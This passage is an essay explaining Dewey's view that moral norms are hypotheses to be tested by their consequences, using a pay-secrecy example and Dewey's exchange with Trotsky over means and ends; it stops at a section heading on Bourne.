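# Dewey's Experimental Theory of Valuation: Moral Norms as Hypotheses Tested by Their Consequences

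## Dewey's proposal and the terms it uses

John Dewey (1859–1952) was an American philosopher who held that people should treat moral norms the way scientists treat hypotheses. A norm is a rule, principle or standard that people use to decide how to act and to hold one another to account. In Dewey's view, people frame a norm to deal with a problem, act on the norm, observe the consequences, and then keep or change it. He developed this view over several decades, in books including *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939).

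Elizabeth Anderson's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects the theory with social change in the United States. During Dewey's lifetime the country went from rural to urban, took in millions of immigrants and fought bitterly over the terms of industrial work. Dewey thought inherited morality suited conditions that had disappeared. He had little more hope for philosophical ethics, because most philosophers were looking for a single fixed principle and he doubted that any such principle could keep up with the changes.

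Dewey states the alternative most plainly in *The Construction of Good*, the tenth chapter of *The Quest for Certainty*. He proposed treating standards, principles and rules as "intellectual instruments to be tested and confirmed—and altered" through the consequences of acting on them. He compared a moral law with a law in physics. Each is a formula for how to respond when certain conditions arise, and people learn whether it is sound by using it. A moral law has authority because the situation urgently needs dealing with, much as people respect a tool for the needs it serves.

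Loyalty to a principle is therefore no virtue in itself. Dewey expected that people would one day be as ashamed of holding a moral belief out of loyalty as a scientist would be of accepting a theory out of reverence for Newton. He also expected them to formulate their beliefs more carefully, since a belief that guides action deserves as much care as the making of a precision instrument.

Dewey wanted people to examine the actual consequences of the norms and institutions they had inherited, and to modify them deliberately rather than throw them out. He wrote that a clean break with custom would probably end in chaos, and that past experience supplies most of what anyone knows about the effects of different ways of living. Much of the knowledge needed to make these changes would have to come from the sciences. He admitted that the sciences did not yet supply enough of it to regulate judgments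 of value very far, but he thought people had more such knowledge than they tried to use.

### The theories of value Dewey opposed

Dewey thought that beliefs about values were in roughly the same state as beliefs about nature before the scientific revolution. People either appealed to standards beyond all experience or accepted their experience without examining it.

Those who appealed beyond experience held that values are eternal standards against which people must measure the inferior goods of ordinary life. Philosophers have mostly said that reason discovers these standards, and religious believers that God revealed them. In *The Construction Of Good*, Dewey traced the doctrine to insecurity. People who could not control the dangers around them sought safety in ritual, Greek thinkers then sought it in rational proof, and for centuries the Christian Church combined the two. Modern science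 undermined the account of reality on which the combination rested. People still professed the doctrine, but in practice they met actual evils with whatever natural means they had.

Dewey objected that eternal standards give no guidance. A scientist does not judge whether a theory is probably true by comparing it with absolute truth, and an architect gets no help from "an ideal at large". When an eternal standard seemed definite enough to act on, Dewey suspected that someone had taken its content from an existing institution or dogma, which the standard then protected from inquiry.

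Other philosophers, who wanted a theory closer to experience, said that whatever people like or enjoy is a value because they like or enjoy it. Dewey agreed that "there is no value except where there is satisfaction," but he thought that liking a thing only raises the question of whether it is worth having. Saying that someone has eaten a thing reports an event, while calling it edible predicts how it will act on a body, which takes knowledge of causes. Dewey made the same distinction between the desired and the desirable, and between what merely satisfies and what is satisfactory, meaning that it still merits approval once people know its conditions and wider consequences. He also pointed out that even the people who equated value with enjoyment wanted to cultivate some tastes over others, although their theory gave them no grounds for doing so because it treated all likings as equally good.

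Dewey thought the failings of each of these doctrines drove people to the other. If values are only likings, nobody can say which likings to encourage, so people who need direction go back to eternal standards. But those standards are remote from anything people actually want, so people go back to their likings.

Ten years later, in *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey answered a different view, emotivism. According to emotivists, a person who says "stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling, much as a groan expresses pain, and says nothing that could be true or false. Emotivism differs from the view that moral statements *report* feelings, because a report such as "I dislike stealing" is false if the speaker doesn't dislike stealing.

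Dewey distinguishes value judgments from both cries and reports of liking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson gives the example of a child who sees an ice cream cone and shouts "goody!" The shout is a cry, but if the child says the word with some self-awareness, meaning roughly "I like ice cream", it is a report. A value judgment comes only when someone asks whether to keep seeking the thing, and the answer involves a claim about what will happen if they do. Because that claim can be wrong, Dewey could agree with the emotivists about cries and disagree with them about judgments.

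### Impulse, habit and custom

If norms are hypotheses, people must be able to change them. Dewey's psychology is largely an account of why they find this hard.

Dewey began with impulse, by which he meant the activity a baby is born with, such as sucking, grasping, crying, and turning toward a face. A newborn cries without a purpose. But crying brings food, and the baby comes to connect the two and eventually cries in order to be fed. It then has what he called an end-in-view, an aim that guides what it is doing now.

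Impulses come first in a person's life, but Dewey thought they explain very little by themselves. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he gives the example of anger, which apart from other people is a physical spasm with no more meaning than a gust of wind on a puddle. Other people's responses turn it into sulking, revenge, or indignation at an injustice. Dewey also noted that much the same impulses lie behind human sacrifice in Peru and the tenderness of St. Francis, so instinct can't explain either one.

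Habit gives impulse its shape. A habit is a learned disposition to respond in a certain way, and it works without the person's attention. A custom is a habit that a group shares and passes on to its children. Dewey thought that people mostly form their personal habits under existing customs, rather than customs forming from the accumulation of individual habits. He compared customs to roads, since few people build private roads when there are roads already. A child picks up the morality of the people around her much as she picks up their language.

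Dewey wrote in *Human Nature and Conduct* that "for practical purposes morals mean customs." People who share a custom expect one another to follow it and feel that breaking it is wrong. Some object that standards with such an origin can have no authority. Dewey answered by comparing morals to language. Nobody invented language on purpose, and grammar books came long afterwards, but language still has rules, and people take pains to teach them and to write well. In Dewey's view, people can adopt more or less intelligent customs, but they cannot step outside custom altogether.

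People can keep following a custom after they have forgotten the reason for it. Anderson gives the example of a food taboo in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a group eats a certain food, a natural disaster follows, and people conclude that the food angered the gods. They stop eating it and teach their children to avoid it. Much later, their descendants are still disgusted by the food, though they no longer remember why anyone gave it up.

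Several things keep such a custom going. People follow it without thinking, so they have no occasion to check whether it still serves its purpose. They have learned a way of acting, and the same act can have different results once the surroundings have changed. They also grow attached to it, and their society's prevailing ideas justify it. Willpower does little to help, because replacing a habit requires knowing what produces habits of that kind. Dewey wrote in *Human Nature and Conduct* that a habit persists, however irrational its origin and however different the present conditions, "until the environment obstinately rejects it".

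He used this against people who defended war or the economic order of his day on the ground that human nature never changes. They had credited native impulses with a permanence that belongs to acquired customs. He thought Aristotle had made the same mistake in holding that slavery was rooted in human nature.

Dewey himself raised a difficulty with changing customs. Customs shape people's impulses, yet people can change a custom only by redirecting those impulses. He saw two ways out of this circle. One was the education of the young, whose habits are not yet fixed. The other was friction between customs. In a complicated society, the habits people learn in business, at home and in church conflict, and this makes new customs possible.

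Dewey thought habit was compatible with thought, and he distinguished intelligent habits from routine ones. A violinist and a performer who plays mechanically both depend on trained habits, but the violinist's habits respond to the music. Dewey wanted people to acquire intelligent habits in morals too, including the habit of examining their customs.

### Prizing and appraising

Dewey distinguished two meanings of the verb "to value" in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916). It can mean to hold something dear, or to judge how much it is worth compared with something else. He later called these prizing and appraising. Prizing is caring for or liking something directly, and it shows in a tendency to seek or protect it. Appraising is judging whether something should be prized, given what it takes to get it and what follows from having it. He called the two together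 valuation.

To show how they work together, Anderson uses the case of a woman who cannot digest lactose, the sugar in milk, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The woman prizes ice cream, meaning that she likes it and eats it without thinking about it. Then she notices that she gets a stomach ache afterwards and works out that the ice cream is the cause. She is now in what Dewey called a problematic situation, in which her habit has failed and she has to inquire before she can go on.

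She can give up ice cream, take a pill that prevents the symptoms, or buy a lactose-free kind. She considers whether the pills have side effects and whether the lactose-free ice cream tastes good. Suppose she finds that it tastes just as good and that the pills would be a nuisance. She then judges that lactose-free ice cream is the best option. This judgment is an appraisal, and it has the form that Dewey gave to value judgments generally: if one acts in this way, certain consequences will follow, and one will value them. Anderson's rough version is "try it, you'll like it". The woman then tries it. If her stomach still hurts, or if she is tired of the ice cream after a week, her judgment was mistaken, and she can use what she learned in her next one.

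Her appraisal depended on things she already prized, such as the taste of ice cream and a day without pain. Dewey agreed that judgment has to stop at things a person simply holds dear while she is deliberating, though she may appraise them on another occasion. The appraisal also changed what she prizes, because she used to go for ice cream out of habit and now wants a particular kind and can say why.

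A moral norm is harder to test because many people act on it and many people, often different ones, live with the results, so the evidence is spread among them. Anderson mentions new regrets, complaints and disapprovals as evidence that can count against a norm. She adds that none of these settles the matter by itself, since a complaint may be unreasonable and a regret may come only from an old habit that is hard to change.

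In the order in which someone would use it, the method goes like this:

1. Notice that a habit or norm has misfired, and describe the problem.
2. Choose an aim, and judge it together with the means it would require.
3. State a norm as a prediction about what will follow if people act on it, and whether they will value the result.
4. Act on the norm in order to learn from the consequences. This is a trial.
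5. Judge the consequences, including those that nobody intended.
6. Keep the norm, revise it or drop it, and stay ready to reopen the question when conditions change.

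## Recognising that a norm has stopped working

People who follow a norm out of habit begin to think about it only when the habit fails. Anderson writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a habit may fail because people lack the means they have relied on, because circumstances have changed, or because they have to deal with others whose customs differ.

Suppose an office has a norm against discussing pay, which for years has spared people some embarrassment. Then the firm has to hire quickly and offers newcomers more than it pays people who have worked there for a decade. The long-serving employees hear rumours and want to know whether to ask for a raise, but the norm keeps them from finding out what their colleagues earn. Keeping quiet no longer serves them, and they are in a problematic situation.

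### The pattern of inquiry

Dewey described how people get out of such a situation in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938). The book uses no formal symbolism, because by "logic" Dewey meant the study of how people inquire. According to *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel said that Dewey wrote the book to help the social sciences progress as fast as the natural sciences, and that the chaos of moral and social thought had driven Dewey's interest in logic all along.

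Dewey thought that all inquiry has the same pattern, whether people are doing physics or deciding how to run an office. He defined it as "the controlled or directed transformation of an indeterminate situation" into one whose parts are clear and fit together. Brown explains in *The Concept of “Situation” in John Dewey’s Logic and Philosophy of Science* that by "situation" Dewey meant the whole setting in which people come across objects and events and have to respond to them, not a single object or event. In the office, the situation includes the firm's pay scales, its hiring, the employees' habits and the norm itself. Bertrand Russell complained that a situation, so defined, could be no smaller than the universe, and that every inquiry would then be an attempt to analyse the universe. Brown answers that Russell overlooked that a situation can be larger than an isolated object but smaller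 than the universe.

Inquiry starts from an unsettled, or "indeterminate", situation, in which something is wrong but nobody can yet say what. Luntley, in *What's the Problem with Dewey?*, calls this stage an "itch", a sense that things do not fit. He objects to commentators who say that inquiry begins with a question, because a person needs some grasp of what is wrong before she can ask one. The employees may feel unhappy with their work for months before any of them connects the trouble with pay.

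Next, people judge that there is a problem and try to say what it is. Dewey reserved the word "problematic" for a situation that people have begun to inquire into. He wrote that to identify the problem "is to be well along in inquiry", because how people describe it determines which facts they look for and which suggestions they take seriously.

People find a possible solution by observing the parts of the situation that are already definite. A University of Houston outline of the chapter includes Dewey's example of a fire in a crowded hall. People in the hall do not know whether they will get out safely, but the fire and the exits are in definite places, and anyone can see how the crowd is moving. Together, these facts suggest a way out. This suggestion is an idea in Dewey's sense, an anticipation of what may happen if people act in a certain way.

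People then reason about what the suggestion implies, using what they have learned from earlier inquiries, until they have something definite enough to try. If someone in the office suggests publishing everyone's salary, the others may point out that a few people would be humiliated, and that publishing the pay range for each job would tell employees most of what they need to know. People do much of this reasoning in imagination, a process Dewey called dramatic rehearsal.

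The firm then tries the idea by publishing the pay ranges, and people see what follows. Hogan (2008), in *The Imaginative Character of Pragmatic Inquiry*, stresses that the trial tests the facts along with the idea. New facts turn up, some of the old ones prove irrelevant, and people may have to go back and reason again. The inquiry ends when it has removed the particular trouble that started it and people can act without hesitation. They can use what they learned in the next inquiry, where they may have to revise it.

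### Describing the problem

Anderson illustrates the connection between problems and solutions with an example from Dewey's *How We Think*. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. At first she only hesitates. Then she thinks "I need to jump across" or "I need to build a bridge". Each thought describes her problem and also proposes a solution. If she needs to jump, she has to find out how wide the ditch is and how far she can jump. If she needs a bridge, she looks for a log. If she finds one that will reach across only at the narrowest point, she can say that she needs to drag it there and walk over. Her problem is then completely described, and she has nothing left to work out.

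She may also learn something that makes her reconsider the walk. The log may be narrow at one end and her balance poor, or there may be a bear on the far side. In that case she was wrong to describe her problem as how to get across, because her problem is how to spend the afternoon.

When a solution fails, people should consider whether they have misdescribed the problem before assuming that they need another solution to it. Anderson compares them to a doctor. If a treatment does not work, the doctor may try a different one, but she may also reconsider the diagnosis. Suppose that the managers in the office think the problem is gossip and forbid it. If people go on gossiping, that shows only that the ban is ineffective, and a stricter ban might do better. But if the gossip stops and experienced employees go on leaving at the same rate, the managers have much better evidence that they have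 misdescribed the problem.

In Hogan's account, Dewey saw two main ways of getting a problem wrong. People may lack the concepts to see how complicated it is, or they may apply the concepts they have without treating them as hypotheses that might not fit. People are prone to the second mistake with moral problems because their words for these problems come from existing customs. In *Essays in Experimental Logic*, Dewey wrote that the fixed meaning of a term expresses a community's habitual attitude toward some recurring difficulty, and that the community holds this meaning up as a standard for its members. For example, a manager who calls conversations about pay "gossip" has already decided that the talk is idle and the talkers are at fault, while describing the same conversations as "comparing wages" leads to different questions.

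### The signs, and the false alarms

People who have only a vague sense that something is wrong can look for signs that a norm is failing. The plainest sign is that someone who follows the norm cannot do what she needs to do, like the employee who cannot tell whether she should ask for a raise.

Conflict is another sign. People may disagree about what the norm requires, or it may clash with another norm they accept. These conflicts often start when newcomers arrive. An employee from a firm where everyone knew everyone's salary might ask her new colleagues what they earn, and they would have to explain, perhaps for the first time, why she shouldn't.

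Anderson lists distress, frustration, anger and apprehension among the experiences that lead people to look for a problem. In *The Quest for Certainty*, his Gifford Lectures, Dewey treated emotion as a response to uncertain conditions in which something is at stake. He thought a strong emotion could overwhelm a person or gather her energy for dealing with the situation. Either way, she can tell from it that something matters to her and may go badly, but not what the cause is.

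Evasion is harder to spot because people may keep professing a norm while quietly evading it. For example, employees may endorse pay secrecy but pass around slips of paper with their salaries written on them. People who evade a norm have less reason to complain about it, so it can appear to work even after most people have stopped following it.

People also evade the doubt itself. In a passage quoted by Striano in *Dewey's Enduring Impact*, Dewey describes an early stage of thinking in which doubt is "no welcome guest but an intruder", and the mind seizes on whatever will get rid of it soonest. In a moral case, the quickest way is usually to blame the people who complain, because if they are merely greedy or oversensitive, nobody has to examine the norm. Some complainers are greedy, but if successive people in the same position make the same complaint, their characters are unlikely to explain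 it.

People also raise false alarms. Brown points out that on Dewey's view they can be mistaken about whether they are in an indeterminate situation at all. Dewey spoke of a "mania of doubting" in people whose doubts have nothing to do with their circumstances. Attachment to habit is a far more common cause of false alarms. When the office publishes its pay ranges, some employees will find it indecent. They have treated pay as private throughout their working lives, and giving up that habit may feel to them just like being wronged.

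Dewey's account suggests some ways of telling the difference. He held that people cannot put an unsettled situation right by changing their own state of mind. One test, therefore, is to ask what trouble would remain if people got used to the change. If an employee got used to seeing the pay ranges on the wall, and nothing else was wrong, no trouble would remain. But an employee who got used to earning less than a newcomer for the same work would still be earning less, and that harm does not depend on how she feels about it.

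People should not answer the question of what *would* remain by waiting to see whether the complaints die down, because they get used to real harms too. Someone who has given up hope of fair pay, for example, may stop wanting it. This is an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk to fit bad circumstances. One would expect complaints to fade whether people were losing an old habit or giving up hope.

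Newcomers provide a better check. They never had the old habit, so if they run into the same difficulty as everyone else, losing it cannot be the reason. It also helps to see who is most uncomfortable, because discomfort from habit should be worst among the people who were most attached to the old norm. If it is worst among the people burdened by the new one, the new norm is more likely to be the cause.

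Even when the harm is real, the norm may not have caused it. The woman who could not digest lactose traced her stomach ache by noticing what she had eaten, but causes are usually harder to find. An office may be losing staff because of a bad norm about pay, a bad manager or a competitor across the street. To find out, people have to compare it with offices that have the same manager or competitor but a different norm, or change the norm and watch what happens. So a sign of failure is a reason to investigate the norm, but rarely enough reason to drop it immediately.

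### Whether the doubt is only in the doubter

All of this assumes that a situation can be unsettled in itself, apart from how anyone feels about it. Donald Mackay questioned Dewey's notion in "What does Mr. Dewey mean by an 'indeterminate situation'?", published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1942. "Indeterminate situation and problem in Dewey's logical theory" took up the subject again in the same journal in 1953.

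The difficulty is that only people seem to doubt. The ditch has a definite width and the log a definite length, and not knowing them is a fact about the walker. If the same is true in general, an "indeterminate situation" is just a person's ignorance or unease, which Dewey has mistakenly attributed to her surroundings. An inquiry would then succeed whenever the person stopped feeling uneasy, and the firm could solve its problem by persuading its employees not to mind. The American philosopher Morris Cohen made a charge of this kind in 1944. According to Hogan, Cohen thought that Dewey had made the end of inquiry subjective by identifying it with the recovery of an individual's equilibrium.

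In the *Logic*, Dewey wrote, "We are doubtful because the situation is inherently doubtful." He thought that doubts with no basis in a situation were pathological, and that a person who tries to settle a real difficulty by working on her own state of mind is withdrawing from reality. In his view, the uncertainty is about how people and their surroundings will interact. The outcome depends on what people do, and they do not yet have a way of acting that will turn out well.

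The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey* explains that Dewey took a lemon's tartness to belong to the interaction between the lemon and the person who tastes it, not to either alone. Similarly, if a walker's usual way of walking won't get her across a ditch to a lake, the problem lies in the mismatch between the width of the ditch and the length of her legs. That mismatch is a fact, since someone watching from a distance could see it before she did, and a change in her mood would not remove it.

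The reply rules out the idea that a firm could end the trouble by persuading its employees not to mind. It also allows for the mistakes described above. Brown criticises the philosopher Tom Burke's interpretation, on which a situation is exactly as it appears to the person in it. According to Brown, a situation includes things the person has not noticed, so she can feel at ease when something is wrong, or uneasy when nothing is.

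Dewey's wording is still awkward. It would be more natural to say that the situation is unsettled and the people in it are doubtful, and this wouldn't weaken his theory. But rewording doesn't fully answer the objection. The ditch is an obstacle only for someone who wants to reach the lake and cannot fly. A situation is unsettled relative to the habits and aims of particular people, and it may be settled for others in the same place.

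### Whose problem it is

The sociologist C. Wright Mills, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the pragmatists, complained that talk of "problems" hides whose problem it is. The norm against discussing pay may work very well for the firm's owners. It keeps wages down and doesn't stop them from doing anything they want to do. The employees who earn too little have a problem, and the owners will have one only if the employees make trouble. Saying that "the office" has a problem with pay makes a conflict between two groups sound like a difficulty they share.

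In *The American Evasion of Philosophy*, Cornel West makes a related criticism of Dewey's position in society by comparing him with Marx. In West's view, Marx wrote from the standpoint of an exploited working class without the vote, while Dewey wrote from the standpoint of rising professionals and managers who sympathised with American workers and had some influence among them. West thinks Marx saw more clearly why early industrial capitalism kept most people from individuality, social freedom and a part in democratic life. If West is right about Dewey's standpoint, it would help explain why Dewey wrote about social conflict in the language of problem-solving, which comes naturally to people whose job is to manage other people's troubles.

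The criticism is serious because, according to Anderson, Dewey judged success relative to people's own descriptions of their problems. If the managers' description is the one that counts, a ban that ends gossip has worked.

The best reply is that Dewey's method does not make the managers' description the only one that counts. According to Anderson, Dewey thought that traditional morality had in practice served elites at the expense of most people, and he wanted people to revise their value judgments in response to the widest consequences for everyone. He also held that the claims people make on one another are a source of moral evidence independent of what any one person wants for herself. On this view, managers who consider only how the norm affects management are ignoring evidence.

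The answer to Mackay's question helps here too. The unsettled situation includes the employees and what they earn, so the owners can be at ease and still be wrong to think that all is well. If the situation were only a feeling of unease, their peace of mind would be some evidence that nothing was wrong.

Luntley adds to this reply by rejecting the view that individuals simply inherit their problems from the culture around them. On his reading of Dewey, inquiry begins with an individual's sense that something does not fit, and the shared culture is a product of earlier inquiries. A person can therefore have a problem before her community has a word for it, and even when those in charge deny it exists.

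But the reply is about what the owners ought to take into account, and it does not prompt them to do so. In Dewey's psychology, people start to reflect when something blocks their habits, and the norm does not block the owners'. The people with the most power to change a norm may therefore have the least reason to think about it, unless those it harms can make themselves heard.

The reply also doesn't cover cases where both sides understand the situation well. The owners may want to keep the norm because it keeps wages down, and the employees may want to end it for the same reason. Further inquiry may only make that conflict clearer. Dewey defined a successful inquiry as one that ends in a unified situation, but there may be no arrangement that both the owners and the employees would accept. He also gave them no fixed ranking of moral considerations to appeal to. Anderson reports that Dewey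 expected permanent conflict between what people want and what others can rightly demand of them, and thought the resolution of any particular conflict would depend on its context. The owners and the employees can agree with this and still disagree about whose description of the problem should prevail.

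## Choosing an aim and judging it together with its means

Once the people in the office have worked out that secrecy about pay is driving experienced employees away, they need an aim. They might try to keep those employees, to pay everyone fairly, or only to stop the rumours. Dewey called such an aim an end-in-view, and he thought people should be ready to change it as they learn what achieving it would require and what would result.

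### What an end-in-view is

Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, quotes Dewey's account of how these aims arise. People form them only when "there is something the matter", such as a need they can't meet or a conflict between things they are inclined to do. The end-in-view is their idea of what would put the trouble right. Similar troubles recur, so people also build up general aims, such as health. Dewey called these abstract because they are not tied to any one case, but he thought people arrived at them through particular cases. In *Theory of Valuation* he gives the example of a doctor, who finds out what is wrong with a particular patient and tries to correct it, rather than working out the treatment from an idea of perfect health. Her general idea of health grows out of treating many such patients.

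An end-in-view differs from the result people actually reach. Someone building a house has an idea of it before it exists and uses that idea to decide what to buy and where to dig. Dewey therefore considered the end-in-view itself a means of directing action. The result includes everything the action brings about, wanted or not. If managers aim to keep their experienced employees, the result may be that those employees stay and newcomers leave.

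An end-in-view is also different from a final end, which is supposed to justify whatever people do for its sake and to need no justification itself. Philosophers have proposed final ends such as happiness and the perfection of human nature. Dewey did not think people needed a final end to choose well.

Dewey thought people could profess an aim without having adopted it. In a passage McDonald quotes, he measures how much a person values an end by the care she takes over the means, however precious she says the end is. By that measure, managers who call fair pay a priority but have never compared their employees' salaries do not value it much.

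### Why people cannot judge an aim on its own

Dewey argued that people don't fully know what they want until they know how they would get it, so they can't fully settle on an aim before they consider the means. Everyone in the office may favour fair pay, but the firm could raise the long-serving employees to the newcomers' level, set a scale that rises with experience, or pay everyone in the same job the same amount. These are different aims, and some employees who wanted fair pay will find that they don't want one of them.

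The means also affect whether an aim is worth pursuing. The woman walking to the lake lost interest in getting there when she saw that she might fall off the log. Similarly, if the firm could afford the raises only by dismissing three people, the employees might give up the idea, even though they would want the extra money as much as before. According to Anderson in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what harm or sacrifice achieving it would involve.

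Consequences continue after people get what they wanted. In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey pointed out that scientists treat every effect as the cause of something else, and he saw no reason to make an exception for human aims. Once everyone in the same job earns the same, for example, people may become less willing to take on its harder parts. The steps people take toward an aim also have effects besides the intended one. Dewey thought that people who say "the end justifies the means" usually forget this and assume that the means will produce the result they want without the other effects such means normally have.

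Dewey illustrated the argument with *Upon Roast Pig*, a comic essay of 1822 by the English writer Charles Lamb. Lamb claims to have learned from a Chinese manuscript that people ate their meat raw for the first seventy thousand ages. Then Bo-bo, a swineherd's son, accidentally burns down the family cottage with the pigs inside. He touches one of the pigs, burns his fingers, puts them in his mouth and discovers roast pork. He and his father keep the secret and repeatedly burn down their cottage to roast more pigs. The neighbours find out and burn their own houses, until a sage realises that a pig can be roasted without burning down a house.

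Dewey asked why it is funny that the villagers burn down houses to eat roast pork. They get exactly what they want, so if an end had value entirely apart from its means, he argued, their method would not be ridiculous. It becomes ridiculous only when one compares the pork with the houses burned to get it, and burning houses with other ways of roasting a pig. He added that a villager who remembered the houses needlessly burned for the meal might enjoy it less.

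The story proves less than Dewey wanted. Someone who believes in fixed ends can also explain that the villagers are foolish because they value houses as well as pork and are wasting houses. When the sage finds a better method, the villagers still want exactly what they wanted before. The story shows that people should consider what they lose by the means they use, which hardly anyone denies, but not that considering this changes what they ought to want.

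Dewey's example of a man buying a suit, which Anderson describes, supports the stronger claim. The man usually cares more about durability and price than about style, but he will wear this suit to interviews for a much better-paid job. He may decide that style matters more than usual because he has to make a good impression, or that durability hardly matters because he will dress differently once he has the job. His usual priorities suited his usual circumstances, so he cannot simply apply them to this choice. He has to decide how much each quality matters here, and he may end up caring more about style than he did before.

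A critic could say that the man wanted a good job all along and merely calculated which suit would help him get it. That explains his interest in style for the interview. It explains less well how he should plan for the future, since he expects the job to change his tastes in ways he cannot predict. He must decide now how far to provide for preferences he does not yet have, and his present preferences do not settle that.

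### The exchange with Trotsky

Dewey applied this argument to politics in an exchange with Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution whom Stalin had driven into exile. At the Moscow Trials, Soviet prosecutors accused Trotsky of conspiring against the Soviet state. Public Seminar's *John Dewey's Encounter with Leon Trotsky* (2014) recounts that Dewey traveled to Mexico to chair a commission of inquiry into the charges. The commission held hearings in April 1937 and cleared Trotsky. According to Novack (1965), a follower of Trotsky, the hearings touched on ethics and politics only in passing, but Trotsky soon wrote an essay on the subject, *Their Morals and Ours*. Dewey replied with *Means and Ends* (August 1938) in the same magazine, *The New International*.

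The question was urgent for the left. Some of Stalin's defenders said that the purges, and perhaps even some falsified evidence, were necessary to preserve socialism. Some of his critics said that Marxism had led to the purges because Marxists believe the end justifies the means, and that Trotsky would have behaved no better in power.

Dewey and Trotsky both rejected any morality based on conscience, a moral sense or eternal truths. Both held that only the end can justify the means. Dewey put this as strongly as Trotsky did, writing that consequences provide "the only justification that can be found for means employed". They also agreed that ends and means depend on each other. Price (2020), in *Our Morals and Theirs*, quotes Trotsky's remark that the two "constantly change places". Trotsky thought that ends need justifying too, and that an end is justified if it leads to greater human power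 over nature and to the abolition of some people's power over others. Dewey observed that non-Marxists could accept this.

Trotsky thought there were limits on what revolutionaries could do. In a passage reprinted in *Workers Vanguard*, he rejects methods that set some workers against others, that try to make the masses happy without their participation, or that teach them to worship leaders and lose faith in themselves. He judges these methods by what they would do to people, which is the kind of judgment Dewey wanted.

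Dewey's disagreement with Trotsky began with the word "end", which can mean either the actual result of an action or the end-in-view, the aim a person has in mind while acting. Trotsky wrote that whatever "really leads to the liberation of mankind" is permissible. If "liberation" refers to the result, people have to find out which measures would bring it about. But a revolutionary who takes it as her end-in-view may feel that her sincere devotion to liberation justifies what she is doing, and see no need to check whether it will work. Dewey thought the second way of thinking had given the maxim "the end justifies the means" its bad name.

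Dewey expected Trotsky to examine every means that might lead to liberation, without deciding in advance what they must be. Instead, Trotsky wrote that the morality of the revolution "deduces a rule of conduct from the laws of the development of society", and above all from the class struggle, "the law of all laws". Dewey was willing to consider class struggle as a means to liberation. He objected to deducing it from a law and to treating it as the only means, because people who do so have no reason to examine its consequences. He compared them to a doctor who deduces the one possible way to health from a law of biology and concludes that no further examination is needed.

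Dewey thought the deduction would fail even if the law were true. People might predict from a law of history what will happen, but it would not follow that the outcome will be liberation or that they should strive for it. They also could not deduce from the law how to conduct the struggle, because there are many ways to do so and they can choose among them only by comparing their consequences. Dewey concluded that Trotsky had avoided one kind of absolutism but adopted another. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* is therefore right that Dewey objected mainly to Trotsky's choosing class struggle without arguing for it, and that their general views of means and ends did not divide them.

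Novack writes that Trotsky wanted to answer Dewey but other work prevented him. A Marxist could reply for him that Marx found the law by studying history, and that it is not unscientific to deduce a course of action from a well-supported law, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug. This is fair, and Dewey's own account of inquiry includes reasoning from what people have already learned. But a doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug still checks whether the patient gets better. Trotsky was prepared to check particular methods this way, as his list of forbidden ones shows. He could not easily check class struggle itself, because if it is the law of all laws, no bad result would be a reason to try something else.

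Dewey also suggested that this way of reasoning might help explain what had happened in the Soviet Union. He called this causal claim only "conceivable", and his 1938 essay contains little evidence for it, but his criticism of Trotsky's reasoning does not depend on it. *Dewey's Critique of Marxism* (Moreno, 1985) reports that Dewey eventually took a firm anti-Marxist position and came to see a mistake about revolutionary means and ends as one reason Marxism could not be fully excused for Stalinism.

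### Whether something must be good in itself

When Dewey criticised Trotsky, he took the value of liberating mankind as given and asked only whether class struggle would lead to it. His critics would say that he had to stop somewhere, because if people judge each end by its consequences, they must judge those consequences by further consequences, and so on forever. They conclude that something must be good in itself. Otherwise, they say, Dewey is left with the view philosophers associate with David Hume, that people simply have desires and can reason only about how to satisfy them.

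Dewey agreed that people have to stop deliberating somewhere, but he denied that they must always stop in the same place. The walker takes her fear of injury for granted when she decides against the log. On another day, perhaps because she has missed so many walks, she may ask whether she is too timid, while taking other things for granted, such as her love of the outdoors. Nor does she have to trace every later consequence of crossing. She began to deliberate because she came to a ditch, and she can stop when she has a satisfactory way of dealing with it.

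This is also why Dewey's view differs from Hume's. Welchman describes Dewey as attacking the myth that people's passions "give" them values. The conclusions a person reaches in deliberation may change what she wants, as they did for the man with the suit, so reason can change the desires she starts from as well as serve them.

The reply explains deliberation well. People do make reasonable decisions without a final end, and a critic who insists that they need one has to explain how they manage without it. The reply is less successful at explaining justification. A man brought up to despise a lower caste might examine his prizings one at a time, relying on the rest, and keep them all. Dewey would tell him to look at the consequences of living by them, including the complaints of the people he despises. But he will judge those complaints by the prizings he already has, and he may think that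 people of that caste always complain. Dewey allows him to examine his contempt later, but nothing in the reply ensures that he will. Anyone who uses the method would do well to write down what she is taking for granted and decide when to re-examine it.

Some critics object that certain things are plainly good or bad whatever their consequences. It seems despicable to laugh at the victims of an earthquake, even if they never hear of it. Anderson explains that Dewey could condemn the laughter at once, without checking whether it hurt anyone. But Dewey thought that people can assess a character trait only by what it typically leads to. Pleasure in other people's suffering tends to lead to cruelty, and it becomes a more settled part of a person's character each time they indulge it. A critic may still think that such pleasure would be bad in someone who could never act on it. Dewey can say little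 in reply except that the critic is imagining the trait without the conduct that makes it what it is.

Dewey accepted that people value things for their own sake. In *Educational Values* he wrote that pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic on its own account, just as they enjoy poetry, and that those who never do will get less use out of it. But he denied that the things people value fall permanently into two classes, ends and mere means. He may have gone too far here. A dental patient wants healthy teeth for their own sake, or for the sake of comfort, but wants the drill only as a way to get them and would gladly do without it.

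But Dewey's method does not require him to win this argument. Even if health is good in itself, the patient still has to decide whether to have this tooth drilled, and that depends on the pain, the expense and how long the repair will last. People who believe in intrinsic goods can judge their aims together with the means, as Dewey recommends. They would only deny that an aim's worth depends entirely on the means it requires and the consequences it has.

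### Bourne's charge

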